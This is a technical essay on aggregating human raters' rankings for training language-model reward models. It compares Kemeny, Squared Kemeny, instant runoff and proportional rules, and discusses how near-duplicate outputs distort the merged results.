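Fairness is a reason to follow a majority of raters only if the raters represent the people whom the language model will affect. Even if 100 randomly sampled users preferred response A to response B by 51–49, that would be weak evidence that most users prefer A. If every split among users was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that most prefer A would be about 58%.

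A biased pool is worse, because adding raters does not correct it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes over raters can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. In an invented example, half of all users are over 50, but only 30 of the 100 raters are. Of those 30, 6 submit ABC and 24 submit BCA. Of the other 70, 45 submit ABC and 25 submit BCA, so the total is again 51–49 for ABC. If the raters are weighted to match the users' ages, however, only 42% favour ABC, and Kemeny's rule returns BCA.

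Developers can make this correction before merging. Each older rater here would count as 1.67 raters and each younger one as 0.71, and both Kemeny's rule and Baldwin's can run on the weighted counts. But developers must have recorded the raters' ages and realised that age mattered, and weighting can't represent a group that has no raters. It also doesn't help people who really are outnumbered, like the poorer applicants in the Pell Grant example.

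## Copying a majority's ranking or giving each group a share

Freeman and colleagues' ranking-majority criterion is an axiom that requires a merging rule to return only the majority's ranking whenever more than half of the raters submit the same one. We can call this majority-copying more plainly. Under such a rule, an outnumbered group can end up with no influence on the result.

### Fifty-one raters with one ranking

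Kemeny's rule copies a ranking that more than half of the raters share, because that ranking has a majority on every pair. Coombs' rule lacks pairwise majority consistency, but it also copies such a ranking. It repeatedly drops the output with the most last places. The raters in the majority all put the same output last, so the rule drops that output first, then works up their ranking in the same way. Freeman and colleagues prove that no other rule that eliminates outputs by awarding points for positions copies a majority's ranking.

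Suppose 51 raters submit the ranking ABC and 49 submit CAB. All 100 prefer A to B, and they split 51–49 on the other two pairs. Kemeny's rule returns ABC, which has 98 pairwise disagreements with the raters, against 100 for ACB. Coombs' rule also returns ABC, because it first eliminates C, which has 51 last places. Instant runoff and Baldwin's rule both eliminate B first and return ACB. B has no first places, and its Borda score is 51, against 98 for C and 151 for A. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit also gives the order ACB.

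It would be easy to take ACB for a concession to the 49, but changing the sizes of the groups gives a different picture:

| Raters for ABC | Raters for CAB | Kemeny, Coombs | Baldwin, pooled fit | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | ABC | ACB | ACB |
| 70 | 30 | ABC | ABC | ACB |
| 99 | 1 | ABC | ABC | ACB |

Baldwin's rule puts C above B only when the smaller group makes up more than a third of the raters. Instant runoff puts C above B even when the smaller group is a single rater and the other 99 all prefer B to C. So a rule can depart from the majority's ranking without dividing influence between the groups in any sensible proportion.

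### The case for copying

If raters differ only through random error, a shared ranking can be very strong evidence. Suppose 51 of 100 raters submit ABC and the rest are distributed roughly as the Mallows model predicts with p at 2/3: 15 submit ACB, 15 BAC, 8 BCA, 7 CAB and 4 CBA. ABC has 72 pairwise disagreements with the submitted rankings, and the runner-up, BAC, has 118. Each extra disagreement halves the likelihood, so ABC is about 70 trillion times as likely as BAC to be the true ranking.

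The same 51 raters are much weaker evidence when the other 49 all submit CAB. ABC is then only four times as likely as ACB. The model is also a poor fit for these rankings. If ABC were the true ranking, each rater would have a 38% chance of submitting ACB or BAC, and the chance that none of the 100 did so would be less than one in a billion billion. How much to trust a majority's ranking therefore depends on the minority's rankings, which a copying rule ignores.

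When raters rank many outputs, random error seldom leaves a majority with identical rankings. For nine outputs and p = 2/3, fewer than one rater in 100 would submit the exact true ranking. If more than half of the raters agreed on all nine places, the developers should ask whether the task was very easy or the raters had copied from the same source.

Giving raters equal voting power doesn't settle whether to copy the majority's ranking or give each group a share. One argument for copying is that if 51 raters prefer B to C, a rule that returns ACB sides with the other 49 on this pair, which seems to give their votes more weight. This argument doesn't depend on whether the majority is right, but it treats every pair as a separate contest in which the larger side takes everything. Under proportional representation, voters also have one vote each, and 49% of them get about 49% of the seats.

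### The case against copying

When two groups want different things, copying the majority's ranking lets a group with 51% determine the whole result. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, give the example of a hotel website where a user asks for a list that depends 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking, so reviews and location have no effect. Lederer et al. accept copying in elections and in the search for a true ranking, but consider it disqualifying here.

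One ranking can dominate the merged result even without a majority of the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income per head, air quality and sunshine, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first seven places of the Kemeny ranking matched the income ranking.

The hotel example doesn't automatically transfer to raters, because the guest has asked for a blend and raters have only said what they prefer. It transfers best when developers mix criteria on purpose, as in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Suppose 51% of the raters in such a project rank whole sets of outputs by helpfulness and 49% by harmlessness, and raters using the same criterion give the same ranking. A rule that copies the majority's ranking would then ignore harmlessness completely, which is surely not what the developers intended when they collected harmlessness judgements. Lederer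 and colleagues also apply their argument to groups of people, such as a hiring committee whose ranking of applicants should reflect the range of interests in a department.

### Squaring the distances

Besides the rule named after him, Kemeny proposed one that minimises the sum of the squared swap distances. Researchers almost entirely ignored it, and Young and Levenglick dismissed it in 1978 because it doesn't follow pairwise majorities. Lederer and colleagues revived it as the Squared Kemeny rule.

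Squaring makes one large disagreement cost more than two small ones. For the 51 raters with ABC and the 49 with CAB, this changes the result:

| Merged ranking | Distance from ABC | Distance from CAB | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 98 | 196 |
| ACB | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| CAB | 2 | 0 | 102 | 204 |

A short calculation gives the general pattern. Suppose there are only two different rankings, which disagree on d pairs, and a share α of the raters submits the first. A merged ranking that lies between them, k swaps from the first, is d − k swaps from the second. Kemeny's average distance is

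αk + (1 − α)(d − k)

This changes at a constant rate as k grows, so the smallest value is always at one end, with the larger group's ranking. The squared version is

αk² + (1 − α)(d − k)²

Its derivative with respect to k is zero when k = (1 − α)d, so the first group loses a fraction of the disputed pairs equal to the other group's share of the raters. The rule rounds k because it must be a whole number. With 51 and 49 raters, k is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98, which rounds to 1 and gives ACB. The result stays ACB as long as each group has more than a quarter of the raters, so two people changing sides no longer moves C from last place to first.

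In real hotel data, the price and review rankings of six hotels differed on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, Squared Kemeny's ranking matched the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the review ranking on three. Lederer and colleagues call this proportional split 2-Rankings-Proportionality. They prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that combines it with reinforcement, equal treatment of all outputs and continuity, which requires that enough copies of one group can outweigh any other group. Young and Levenglick had already characterised Kemeny's rule by reinforcement, equal treatment and a Condorcet axiom. The two rules therefore share most of their justification, and a developer who accepts the shared axioms still has to choose between letting a majority win every pair and dividing the disputed pairs among the groups.

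With more than two rankings, Squared Kemeny behaves like a mean and Kemeny's rule like a median, at least when the rankings form a suitable sequence. For the 12 raters who disagreed about length, the possible rankings from short to long are BCA, CBA, CAB and ACB, each one swap from the next. If we number these positions 0 to 3, four raters are at 0, three at 1 and five at 3. The median is 1, so Kemeny's rule returns CBA. The mean is 18/12 = 1.5, so Squared Kemeny returns a tie between CBA and CAB. C is still first, but A now ties with B because of the five raters who want long outputs.

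Averaging lets a rater gain by exaggerating. If one of the three CBA raters submits BCA instead, the mean falls to 17/12, which rounds to 1, and CBA, that rater's true ranking, becomes the only result. Lederer and colleagues note that Squared Kemeny fails even a weaker condition against manipulation that Kemeny's rule satisfies.

Squared Kemeny is a compromise rule that scores whole rankings, so by the result of Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia it is also a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of error. In that model, the chance of a ranking falls with the square of its distance from the truth, which makes large errors much rarer than in the Mallows model. On the profile with 51 ABC raters and 49 scattered ones, Squared Kemeny also returns ABC, with a total squared distance of 126 against 198 for BAC. A developer who chose it for fear of systematic disagreement would therefore get the same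 ranking as from Kemeny on this profile, even if the disagreement turned out to be random.

Careless raters can still make the merged ranking worse under Squared Kemeny. Suppose 90 raters submit ABCDE and 10 misread the instructions and submit the reverse. Squared Kemeny gives those 10 raters their proportional share, which is one of the ten pairs, so it swaps two neighbouring outputs that the other 90 ranked correctly, while Kemeny's rule returns ABCDE.

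Squared Kemeny also needs complete rankings, so a team that has collected only separate comparisons can't use it. Pairwise counts don't determine its result. The earlier two-rater juries, one with ABC and CBA and the other with ACB and BCA, have the same counts on every pair, but Squared Kemeny rules out ABC for the first and allows it for the second. Like Kemeny's rule, it is NP-hard to compute in general but manageable for nine outputs.

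### How little a group can get

The exact proportions hold for two rankings and for suitable sequences. For other profiles, Lederer and colleagues prove a weaker bound with a simple argument. Let M be the number of pairs, and suppose a share α of the raters submits one ranking. Returning that ranking would cost at most (1 − α)M², because its supporters are at distance 0 and nobody else can be further away than M. A merged ranking at distance d from it costs at least αd². Squared Kemeny picks the lowest cost, so αd² can't exceed (1 − α)M², which gives

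d ≤ M × √((1 − α)/α)

The bound guarantees agreement on half of the pairs for a ranking that 80% of the raters share. At 51% it guarantees agreement on only about 2% of the pairs, and at 50% or less it guarantees nothing. A second bound covers groups whose members submit different rankings. If we ignore a term that matters less as outputs are added, this bound guarantees nothing once the group's share of the raters falls to 25%.

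Actual results are usually better than these bounds. Lederer and colleagues computed exact worst cases for small numbers of outputs. They found that the largest possible distance between a ranking and the combined result shrinks roughly in step with growth in that ranking's share, except when the share is small. A ranking with about 17% of the weight can still be completely reversed. They also simulated profiles of 40 rankings, with three quarters drawn from one cluster and the rest from another. Kemeny's results lay inside the larger cluster, and Squared Kemeny's lay between the two.

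Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, sets a clearer standard. If a share α of the raters submits a ranking, the merged ranking must agree with it on at least αM pairs, rounded down. Squared Kemeny fails this with only five outputs:

- 10% of the raters submit ABCDE
- 30% submit AEDCB
- 30% submit BEDCA
- 30% submit CDEBA

The five outputs form ten pairs, so the first group deserves to have the merged ranking agree with it on one. Squared Kemeny returns EDCBA, the exact reverse of that group's ranking. The other groups put A either first or last, and the rule limits its largest penalties by moving A down while reversing the small group's order for the remaining outputs. Lederer extends the example to any larger number of outputs. With 20 outputs, the small group has only about 2% of the raters, but it deserves agreement on four pairs and still gets none.

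This standard also counts pairs that nobody disputes, which makes it easier to meet. With 51 ABC raters and 49 CAB raters, the final ranking should agree with the smaller group on 49% of the three pairs, which rounds down to one. Both rankings put A above B, so copying the majority's ranking passes. In the earlier example with 60 ABC raters and 40 CBA raters, copying the majority's ranking fails because the two groups order every pair differently.

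### Paying for places

Lederer meets the standard with the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which fills the merged ranking from the top. Each group starts with a budget equal to its share of all the pairs of outputs. In each round, the rule weights each group's Borda scores by its remaining budget and gives the next place to the output with the highest total score. It then deducts the number of outputs still to be placed from the groups' budgets, in proportion to how much each group contributed to the winning score, but never deducts more than a group has left.

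With three outputs, the 51 raters start with 1.53 and the 49 with 1.47. A has the highest score in the first round, 2 × 1.53 + 1.47 = 4.53. First place costs 2, of which the larger group pays 1.35 and the smaller 0.65. That leaves the larger group with 0.18 and the smaller with 0.82, so the smaller group chooses C for second place and the result is ACB. With 99 raters against one, the larger group would still have nearly all the money in the second round, and the result would be ABC.

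Groups of raters with similar but not identical rankings get less protection. Lederer proves that the members of a group with a share α of the raters agree with the merged ranking on an average of at least αM/4 − 3/16 of the M pairs. For 40% of the raters and nine outputs, this is about 3.4 of the 36 pairs, whereas they would be guaranteed 14 if they all submitted the same ranking. A more complicated version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, also ensures that the merged ranking contains enough pairs that at least one member of any group supports. The simpler rule can fall short of this, but Lederer's counterexample uses 26 outputs, and the rule misses by only one pair, with 292 instead of 293. A jury that ranks nine outputs therefore has little reason to prefer the Flow-adjusting Borda rule.

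A bigger concern for reward modelling is that smaller groups gain influence only further down the ranking. Initial budgets are proportional to group size, so this rule first picks the ordinary Borda winner, which the pooled fit also puts first. If developers then train the language model to strongly favour the highest reward, users will rarely see the outputs whose rank reflects the smaller group's preferences.

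### Protection from last place

Minority protection restricts an output's position in the merged ranking rather than the order of each pair. With m outputs, if more than 1/m of the raters put the same output first, the rule must not place it last. Kemeny's and Coombs' rules violate this in the 51/49 profile, where 49% of the raters put C first but both rules place it last. Any rule that copies a majority's ranking must also place C last, so no rule can satisfy both axioms with three outputs. Baldwin's rule also violates minority protection, because five of the 12 raters who disagreed about length put A first and the rule returns CBA, with A last.

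Instant runoff satisfies minority protection because it starts by dropping an output with the fewest first places. The first places add up to the number of raters, so at least one of the m outputs is ranked first by 1/m of the raters or fewer, and the dropped output can't have more than that. Lederer, who uses this axiom in a characterisation of instant runoff, adds a stronger guarantee for groups. If more than 1/k of the raters prefer every output in some set to every output outside it, at least one output from the set reaches the top k − 1 places. Suppose a jury ranks three short outputs and six long ones, and 26% of the raters prefer every short output to every long one. Instant runoff then puts a short output among the first three, even if those raters disagree about which short output is best.

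Instant runoff's guarantee may be worth more to a minority than a share of the pairs, because it applies near the top of the ranking. But the guarantee is desirable only where the minority's wishes deserve protection. Suppose three outputs answer a request for dangerous instructions, and 34% of the raters like the most dangerous one best. Instant runoff can't put that output last, even if the other 66% of raters all rank it last. Dividing influence in proportion makes sense for length or tone, where the people who disagree are also the people affected, but much less sense where one group's preferred output would harm others.

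### A ranking that nobody submitted

One objection to proportional merging is that it can produce a ranking no group wants. None of the 100 raters submitted ACB, whereas copying the majority's ranking would have completely satisfied 51 of them.

ACB contains no arbitrary choices, since everyone prefers A to B, 51 raters prefer A to C, and 49 prefer C to B. Lederer and colleagues prove that Squared Kemeny is efficient, meaning that no other ranking is closer to some raters' rankings without being further from others'. The rule therefore never reverses a preference that all the raters share.

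A proportional ranking can still go against a preference that every rater shares. In an example from Lederer, six raters submit the six possible orders of A, B and C, always followed by D and then E. The proportional standard requires the final ranking to agree with each rater on at least one pair. DEABC meets it because every rater puts D above E, even though they all want D and E at the bottom. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule can't return DEABC, because no rater would use any of their budget to put E second. Guaranteeing each rater a share of pairs is therefore too weak on its own, and developers need to combine it with some form of unanimity.

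A merged ranking can be efficient in swap distance and still lead to a response that every rater finds worse than a coin toss between the two groups' favourites. With 60 ABC raters and 40 CBA raters, Squared Kemeny returns a tie between ACB and BAC. Suppose the tie-break picks BAC and the language model then always produces B. On the earlier scale from 0 for a last choice to 1 for a favourite, tossing a coin between A and C would give every rater 0.5 on average. If B is worth 0.3 to every rater, it is worse for everyone than the coin toss, and the compromise is something that nobody wants. If B is worth 0.8, it is better for everyone. A developer who wants to merge proportionally therefore has reason to ask how good the middle options are.

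### Giving groups a share of the outputs

The coin toss suggests dividing the language model's outputs between groups instead of dividing the pairs in a ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops such a method, which makes the model's output probabilities reflect how many raters hold each view. Under full proportionality, a model trained on the 51/49 profile would produce A about 51% of the time and C about 49%.

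The method estimates group sizes from anonymous pairwise comparisons. This is possible because raters who like an output best prefer it to every other output, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest level of support against any rival. In the 51/49 profile, these limits are 51% for A, 0% for B and 49% for C. They add up to 100%, so each must be the true share. With the 12 raters, the limits are five for A, four for B and seven for C. These add up to 16, more than the 12 first choices available, so the true shares remain uncertain. For example, C could have anywhere from three to seven first choices.

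*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that its method satisfies two familiar axioms and two new ones. The familiar ones are monotonicity, under which extra support never hurts an output, and Pareto efficiency, a form of unanimity. Of the new ones, population-proportional alignment ties a group's influence to its size, and population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting. A softmax setting lets developers move gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing the Condorcet winner. The experiments test the method in a tabular setting, which stores a separate value for each output, and with the function approximation that large language models require, where a trained model computes the values.

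Proportional outputs satisfy fewer users on average. In the necklace example, a language model that always gives the short answer satisfies 60% of users. If it gives the short answer 60% of the time and the long one 40%, it satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The smaller group goes from never getting its preferred answer to getting it 40% of the time, but the larger group loses more in total. Developers who can tell the two groups apart could avoid this loss by using a separate reward for each.

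The estimate of group sizes also assumes that the raters in each group have stable preferences, which anonymous comparisons can't confirm. If every rater chose the short output 60% of the time, the language model would still produce the long one 40% of the time, even though no group prefers it. Developers should therefore repeat some comparisons with the same raters before giving any group a share of the outputs.

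## Duplicate and near-duplicate outputs

The examples so far have taken the set of outputs as given, but developers usually create it by sampling one language model several times on the same prompt, and many of the outputs are paraphrases of each other. Halpern and colleagues treat such near-duplicates as a structural feature of generated text. If three of four outputs give the same answer in different words, a rule that adds up comparisons counts that answer three times.

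People can also add duplicates on purpose. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, note that it is easy to add a slightly altered copy of an AI output to an evaluation. They also recount that Nicolaus Tideman, who proposed the main axiom against the effects of duplicates in 1987, once won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

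### Clones and instant runoff

Clones are outputs that every rater ranks consecutively, though raters may disagree about their order. Clone independence requires that adding or removing clones of an output leaves the ranking of everything else unchanged. Freeman and colleagues make this precise for rules that return rankings. Deleting all but the highest-placed clone from the merged ranking must give the ranking that the rule returns when the profile contains only one of the clones.

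Suppose 12 raters submit 5 ABC, 4 BCA and 3 CAB. Instant runoff drops C, which has three first places. A then leads B by 8–4, so the result is ABC. Now add A′, a paraphrase of A, as in an example from Berker and colleagues:

- 3 raters submit AA′BC
- 2 submit A′ABC
- 4 submit BCA′A
- 3 submit CA′AB

A′ has only two first places, so instant runoff drops it. Both raters who put A′ first have A next, so A now has the same five first places it had without A′. The count then continues as before and produces the ranking ABCA′. Deleting A′ gives ABC, as the axiom requires.

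The general proof follows the first places in the same way:

1. At the start, the clones share the first places that a single copy would have had. Every other output has the same number as before.
2. If the rule drops an output that is not a clone, that output has no more first places than any clone. A single copy would have had at least as many as any one clone, so the rule could have dropped the same output without the duplication.
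3. If the rule drops a clone while others remain, all its first places go to the other clones, because nothing else lies between them in any ranking.
4. Once only one clone is left, it has exactly the first places of a single copy, and the remaining eliminations are the same.

Freeman and colleagues show that this also works with ties, provided the rule returns every ranking that tie-breaking could produce. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that eliminates outputs based on points for their positions in the rankings is clone independent.

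The guarantee covers only the best-placed copy. In the example, A comes first and its paraphrase comes last. If the definition kept the lowest clone instead, the comparison would be between BCA and ABC, and instant runoff would fail. Boehmer and colleagues use that version, which favours the mirror image of instant runoff. This mirror-image rule repeatedly gives the highest free place to the output with the fewest last places.

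### Three rules that fail

Kemeny's rule is not clone independent. Suppose that, of 15 raters, 5 rank three outputs ABC, 6 rank them BCA and 4 rank them CAB. The majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 3, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 5. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters, and each majority a ranking reverses adds its margin to that total. BCA reverses only A's majority over B, which has the smallest margin, so Kemeny's rule returns BCA.

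Now the developers sample a paraphrase of B, and every rater places it next to B. Putting both copies above A goes against A's majority of 3 over each copy, which adds 6. Putting A first goes against only C's majority of 5 over A. Kemeny's rule therefore returns A, the two copies of B, and then C. A has risen from last place to first, although no rater has changed their mind about A, B or C.

Coombs' rule repeatedly eliminates the output with the most last places, so duplicating an output can help it by splitting its last places between the copies. If 5 raters rank three outputs ABC and 4 rank them CAB, the rule eliminates C, which has five last places, then B, and returns ABC. Suppose C′, a duplicate of C, is added, and 3 raters now rank the outputs ABCC′, 2 rank them ABC′C and 4 rank them CC′AB. B now has four last places, C′ three and C two, so the rule eliminates B first, then A, then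 C′, and returns CC′AB.

| Round | Last places | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B 4, C′ 3, C 2, A 0 | B |
| 2 | A 4, C′ 3, C 2 | A |
| 3 | C′ 7, C 2 | C′ |

The result is CC′AB, which puts C first even though five of the nine raters rank it below A and B. Coombs' rule returns any ranking that more than half of the raters submit, and these five all submitted ABC before C′ was added. They disagree about whether C or C′ is worse, so no ranking now has a majority. When the outputs include many paraphrases, this guarantee will seldom apply.

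Freeman and colleagues test Baldwin's rule on the same four raters, 2 ABC, 1 BCA and 1 CAB, for whom it allowed only ABC. They duplicate A, which gives AA′BC, A′ABC, BCAA′ and CAA′B. The Borda scores are 8 for A, 6 for A′, and 5 each for B and C. If the tie-break eliminates B first, A′ is eliminated next, and A and C then tie at two raters each. If C wins that tie, the result is CAA′B. Deleting A′ leaves CAB, which the rule did not allow before A was duplicated.

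That failure depends on ties, but others do not. Suppose 14 raters submit 5 ABC, 5 BCA and 4 CAB. The Borda scores are 14 for A, 15 for B and 13 for C, so Baldwin's rule drops C. A then beats B by 9–5, and the final ranking is ABC. If the developers add a copy of C and the raters split evenly between the copies, the scores become 19 for A, 25 for B and 20 for each copy of C. Baldwin's rule now drops A first, and B wins. A falls from first place to last because nine raters prefer C to A, and the rule now counts that preference twice, once for each copy.

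### Duplicates in a pooled fit

The pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by Borda score, so duplicates affect its ranking as they affect Borda's. They also change the gaps between rewards. When 51 raters submitted ABC and 49 submitted BCA, the fit put B's reward 0.71 above A's. If the developers add one copy of C, and the raters split evenly between C and its copy, the gap grows to 1.20. The fit then implies that 77% of raters prefer B to A, up from 67%.

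*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which adding a copy of an output changes the winner. In the example, 40% of raters lean towards the ranking ABC, 30% towards CAB and 30% towards BCA. Each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, with rewards of about 4.6, 2.3 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. The table gives the share of comparisons each output wins, and the sum of these shares with and without a copy of C.

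| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum without C′ | Sum with C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 64% | 45% | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| B | 36% | – | 64% | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| C | 55% | 36% | – | 0.91 | 1.41 |

The copy adds 0.45 to A's total and 0.64 to B's, so B overtakes A. Collecting more labels would not help, because these shares describe the whole population.

Copying an output can help a rival that does well against it. Here the copy of C helps B, the output that does best against C. Under Kemeny's rule, the copy of B helped A, which beats B. Someone trying to manipulate a pooled fit would therefore gain more by adding paraphrases of answers that their favourite beats than by adding paraphrases of the favourite.

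### Weighting outputs by how unusual they are

If developers can recognise exact clones, they can easily handle them by combining the labels of identical texts before training. Paraphrases are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues represent each output as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that captures a text's content. They define two outputs as approximate clones if their points are very close together.

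A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that when developers add an output within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing output's reward changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that the labels match the population's true preferences before and after the addition. Without that assumption, a new output may bring useful new labels that should change the rewards.

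Robustness to approximate clones requires more than clone independence does. It requires nearly equal rewards for two paraphrases, whereas instant runoff may rank one first and the other last.

The standard fit fails even with a penalty on large rewards, because the penalty shrinks the rewards but leaves their order unchanged. In the example above, B still overtakes A. Since C′ is an exact copy, choosing a smaller ε can't prevent this.

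Procaccia and colleagues change how much each output counts. They define a space of all possible outputs and give each output in the dataset a weight, equal to the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the dataset. Training then maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w(X) × w(Y) × p(X,Y) × ln P(X over Y) − (λ/2) × Σ w(X) × r(X)²

Here w is the weight, p(X,Y) is the share of raters who prefer X to Y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A comparison between two outputs from crowded regions gets little weight.

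The paper illustrates the weights with outputs at three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an approximate clone of the third output at (0.9, 1) gives the clone a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375, so the weights of the other two outputs fall only a little.

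The weighted fit orders outputs by their weighted win rate, in which a win over Y counts in proportion to w(Y). In the example with A, B and C, suppose each output starts with a third of the space. Adding C′ splits C's third between the two copies, so every win rate stays the same and A remains first.

The method's proof of robustness assumes that each rater's own rewards change only gradually across the embedding space and that every pair of outputs has plenty of comparisons. Under these assumptions, an approximate clone at distance ε shifts rewards by at most a constant times √ε, so the limit is one tenth as large for a clone 100 times closer.

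One experiment tests the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the raters. Of these raters, 40% ranked romance first, then art, then food. Another 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance. A second dataset included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are approximate clones of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the results are averages over 20 training runs.

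With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed and romance still had the highest. The result held for two definitions of the space of possible outputs.

The raters' preferences reproduce the cycle in the mathematical example, with romance as A, art as B and food as C, so the experiment confirms that the effect still occurs when a small neural network is trained. It doesn't measure how common the effect is. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that ordinary answers to the prompt would divide so neatly into topics. Each output in the experiment also appears in only one comparison, unlike in the theory, so they suggest grouping similar outputs into clusters and treating each cluster as one output with many comparisons.

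The weighted result no longer depends on how often the language model produced each answer, but it does depend on the embedding and on where the developers draw the boundaries of the space of possible outputs. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that C fills half of that space, and A and B a quarter each. A's weighted win rate is then 0.510 and B's is 0.535, so B comes first even without duplicates.

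### Near-clones in rankings

Raters' rankings can also identify duplicates, without an embedding. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two outputs are to being clones by the share of raters who place another output between them, and by the average number of outputs that raters place between them.

The measures can differ widely. In one of his examples, ten raters rank 100 outputs. Nine of them place a certain pair side by side, and the tenth places the other 98 outputs between the two. Only 10% of the raters separate the pair, but the average number of outputs between the two is 9.8.

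Clone independence is fragile. Suppose 50 raters submit ABC, 50 submit CBA and one submits ACB. Only the last rater separates A from B by placing C between them. Instant runoff elects A. If A and B were interchangeable, B should win once A is removed, but C beats B 51–50. Delemazure proves that every rule that follows the majority on two outputs has this problem, however small the share of raters who separate the pair.

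He then tries a weaker requirement, under which developers need only be able to remove one of the two near-clones safely. With three outputs and no ties, instant runoff meets it as long as no more than a third of the raters separate the pair. With four or more outputs it can fail however few raters do. One of his profiles, with 401 raters, shows how:

- 99 raters submit ABCD, 99 BACD and 99 DABC
- 100 submit CDAB
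- 2 submit ADBC and 2 BDAC

Only the last four raters place anything between A and B. When both are present, D has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, its votes go to A, and A wins. If either A or B is missing, C drops out first, its votes go to D, and D wins 201–200. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, two clone-independent rules that follow pairwise majorities, also fail the weaker requirement.

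The failures are less frequent in real rankings. Delemazure's most relevant dataset comes from experiments in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions on a political topic. Of the 2,581 profiles, 36.5% contained at least one pair of exact clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. The table shows how often removing one clone from a pair left the winner unchanged. If the removed clone had won, a win for the remaining clone counts as unchanged.

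| Rule | Exact clones | One rater in five separates them | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 62% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% |
| Most first places | 91% | 73% | 48% |

The closer two statements were to being clones, the safer it was to remove one, and clone-independent rules still did clearly better than the others on near-clones. A set of 1,070 Scottish local elections had no exact clones, but near-clones were common and were nearly always candidates of the same party. Instant runoff satisfied clone independence for 94% of those pairs and Borda for 84%.

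These figures cover only winners, and Delemazure did not test Kemeny's, Coombs' or Baldwin's rule. Some clones in the deliberation data are not paraphrases. If all five people submit the same ranking, any two neighbouring statements count as clones, whatever their content.

### Composition consistency

Clone independence does not determine which clone should rank highest. In the example with 12 raters, nine prefer A′ to A, but instant runoff ranks the outputs A, B, C, A′ from best to worst. A reward model trained on that ranking would have to give nearly identical texts the best and the worst reward, and it would favour the phrasing that most raters like less.

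Composition consistency is a stronger axiom that rules this out. The rule must give the same result as a procedure in two steps:

1. Treat each group of clones as one output and merge the rankings of the groups.
2. Merge the rankings within each group separately, and insert the result where the group stands.

For the 12 raters, instant runoff ranks the groups A, B, C and ranks A′ above A within the first group. Composition consistency therefore requires the ranking A′, A, B, C. Berker and colleagues prove that any composition-consistent rule is also clone independent.

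They also prove that no rule that returns rankings and treats all raters alike can satisfy it on every profile. For example, if one of two raters submits ABC and the other CBA, then A and B are clones, and so are B and C. Each pair is split evenly, so a rule that treats all raters alike and all outputs alike must allow both orders within any two-way comparison. Grouping A with B then allows BAC but not ACB, because C can't stand between them. Grouping B with C does the reverse, so no set of results satisfies both.

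The conflict comes from exact ties, and Berker and colleagues observe that an odd number of raters avoids it. Five raters could therefore use the two steps with any of the rules in this comparison. For certain kinds of profile, some of the rankings Kemeny's rule produces already agree with the two-step result. But the procedure has no effect unless there are exact clones, so a single rater can disable it by ranking another output between two paraphrases.

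### When a duplicate is not redundant

All of this assumes that duplicates add nothing new, which is doubtful when raters have different values. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that replacing an adjective with a synonym would produce an approximate clone. But suppose two outputs are identical except that one uses "estate tax" and the other "death tax". Their embeddings may be nearly identical while raters split along political lines over which output is better. Treating the outputs as duplicates would remove a real disagreement from the data.

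Rankings can also make distinct outputs look like duplicates. When 60 raters submit ABC and 40 submit CBA, every rater places B next to both A and C. B therefore counts as a clone of each, even if A is a long answer, C a short one and B a compromise between them. Because B and C are clones, clone independence requires A to rank above both, just as it would if only A and B were present. The axiom forbids putting the compromise first, even if all 100 raters find B nearly as good as their favourite. Squared Kemeny allows BAC here and so violates clone independence, but this is hardly a defect. Developers should check the texts as well as the rankings before they call two outputs duplicates.

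Random error also hides true duplicates by separating them in raters' rankings. In the Mallows model with p = 2/3 and three outputs, a rater places the second and third outputs of the true ranking next to each other 71% of the time, but all five members of a jury do so only 19% of the time.

Another objection is that duplicates show what the language model tends to produce. If eight of ten sampled outputs are versions of one answer, an output's ordinary win rate estimates how often raters would prefer it to the model's typical answer. That is useful when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The weighted fit instead estimates the win rate against a random point in the space of possible outputs, and Procaccia and colleagues concede that many such points may not correspond to reasonable answers.

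However, frequency is a poor reason for ranking A above B. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, the model changes while developers collect data, so the frequencies soon go out of date. Developers can still use the extra labels by averaging the comparisons for all versions of an answer, which makes the estimate more precise while counting the answer only once. Paraphrases can also serve as rough repeat questions, which help measure each rater's consistency.

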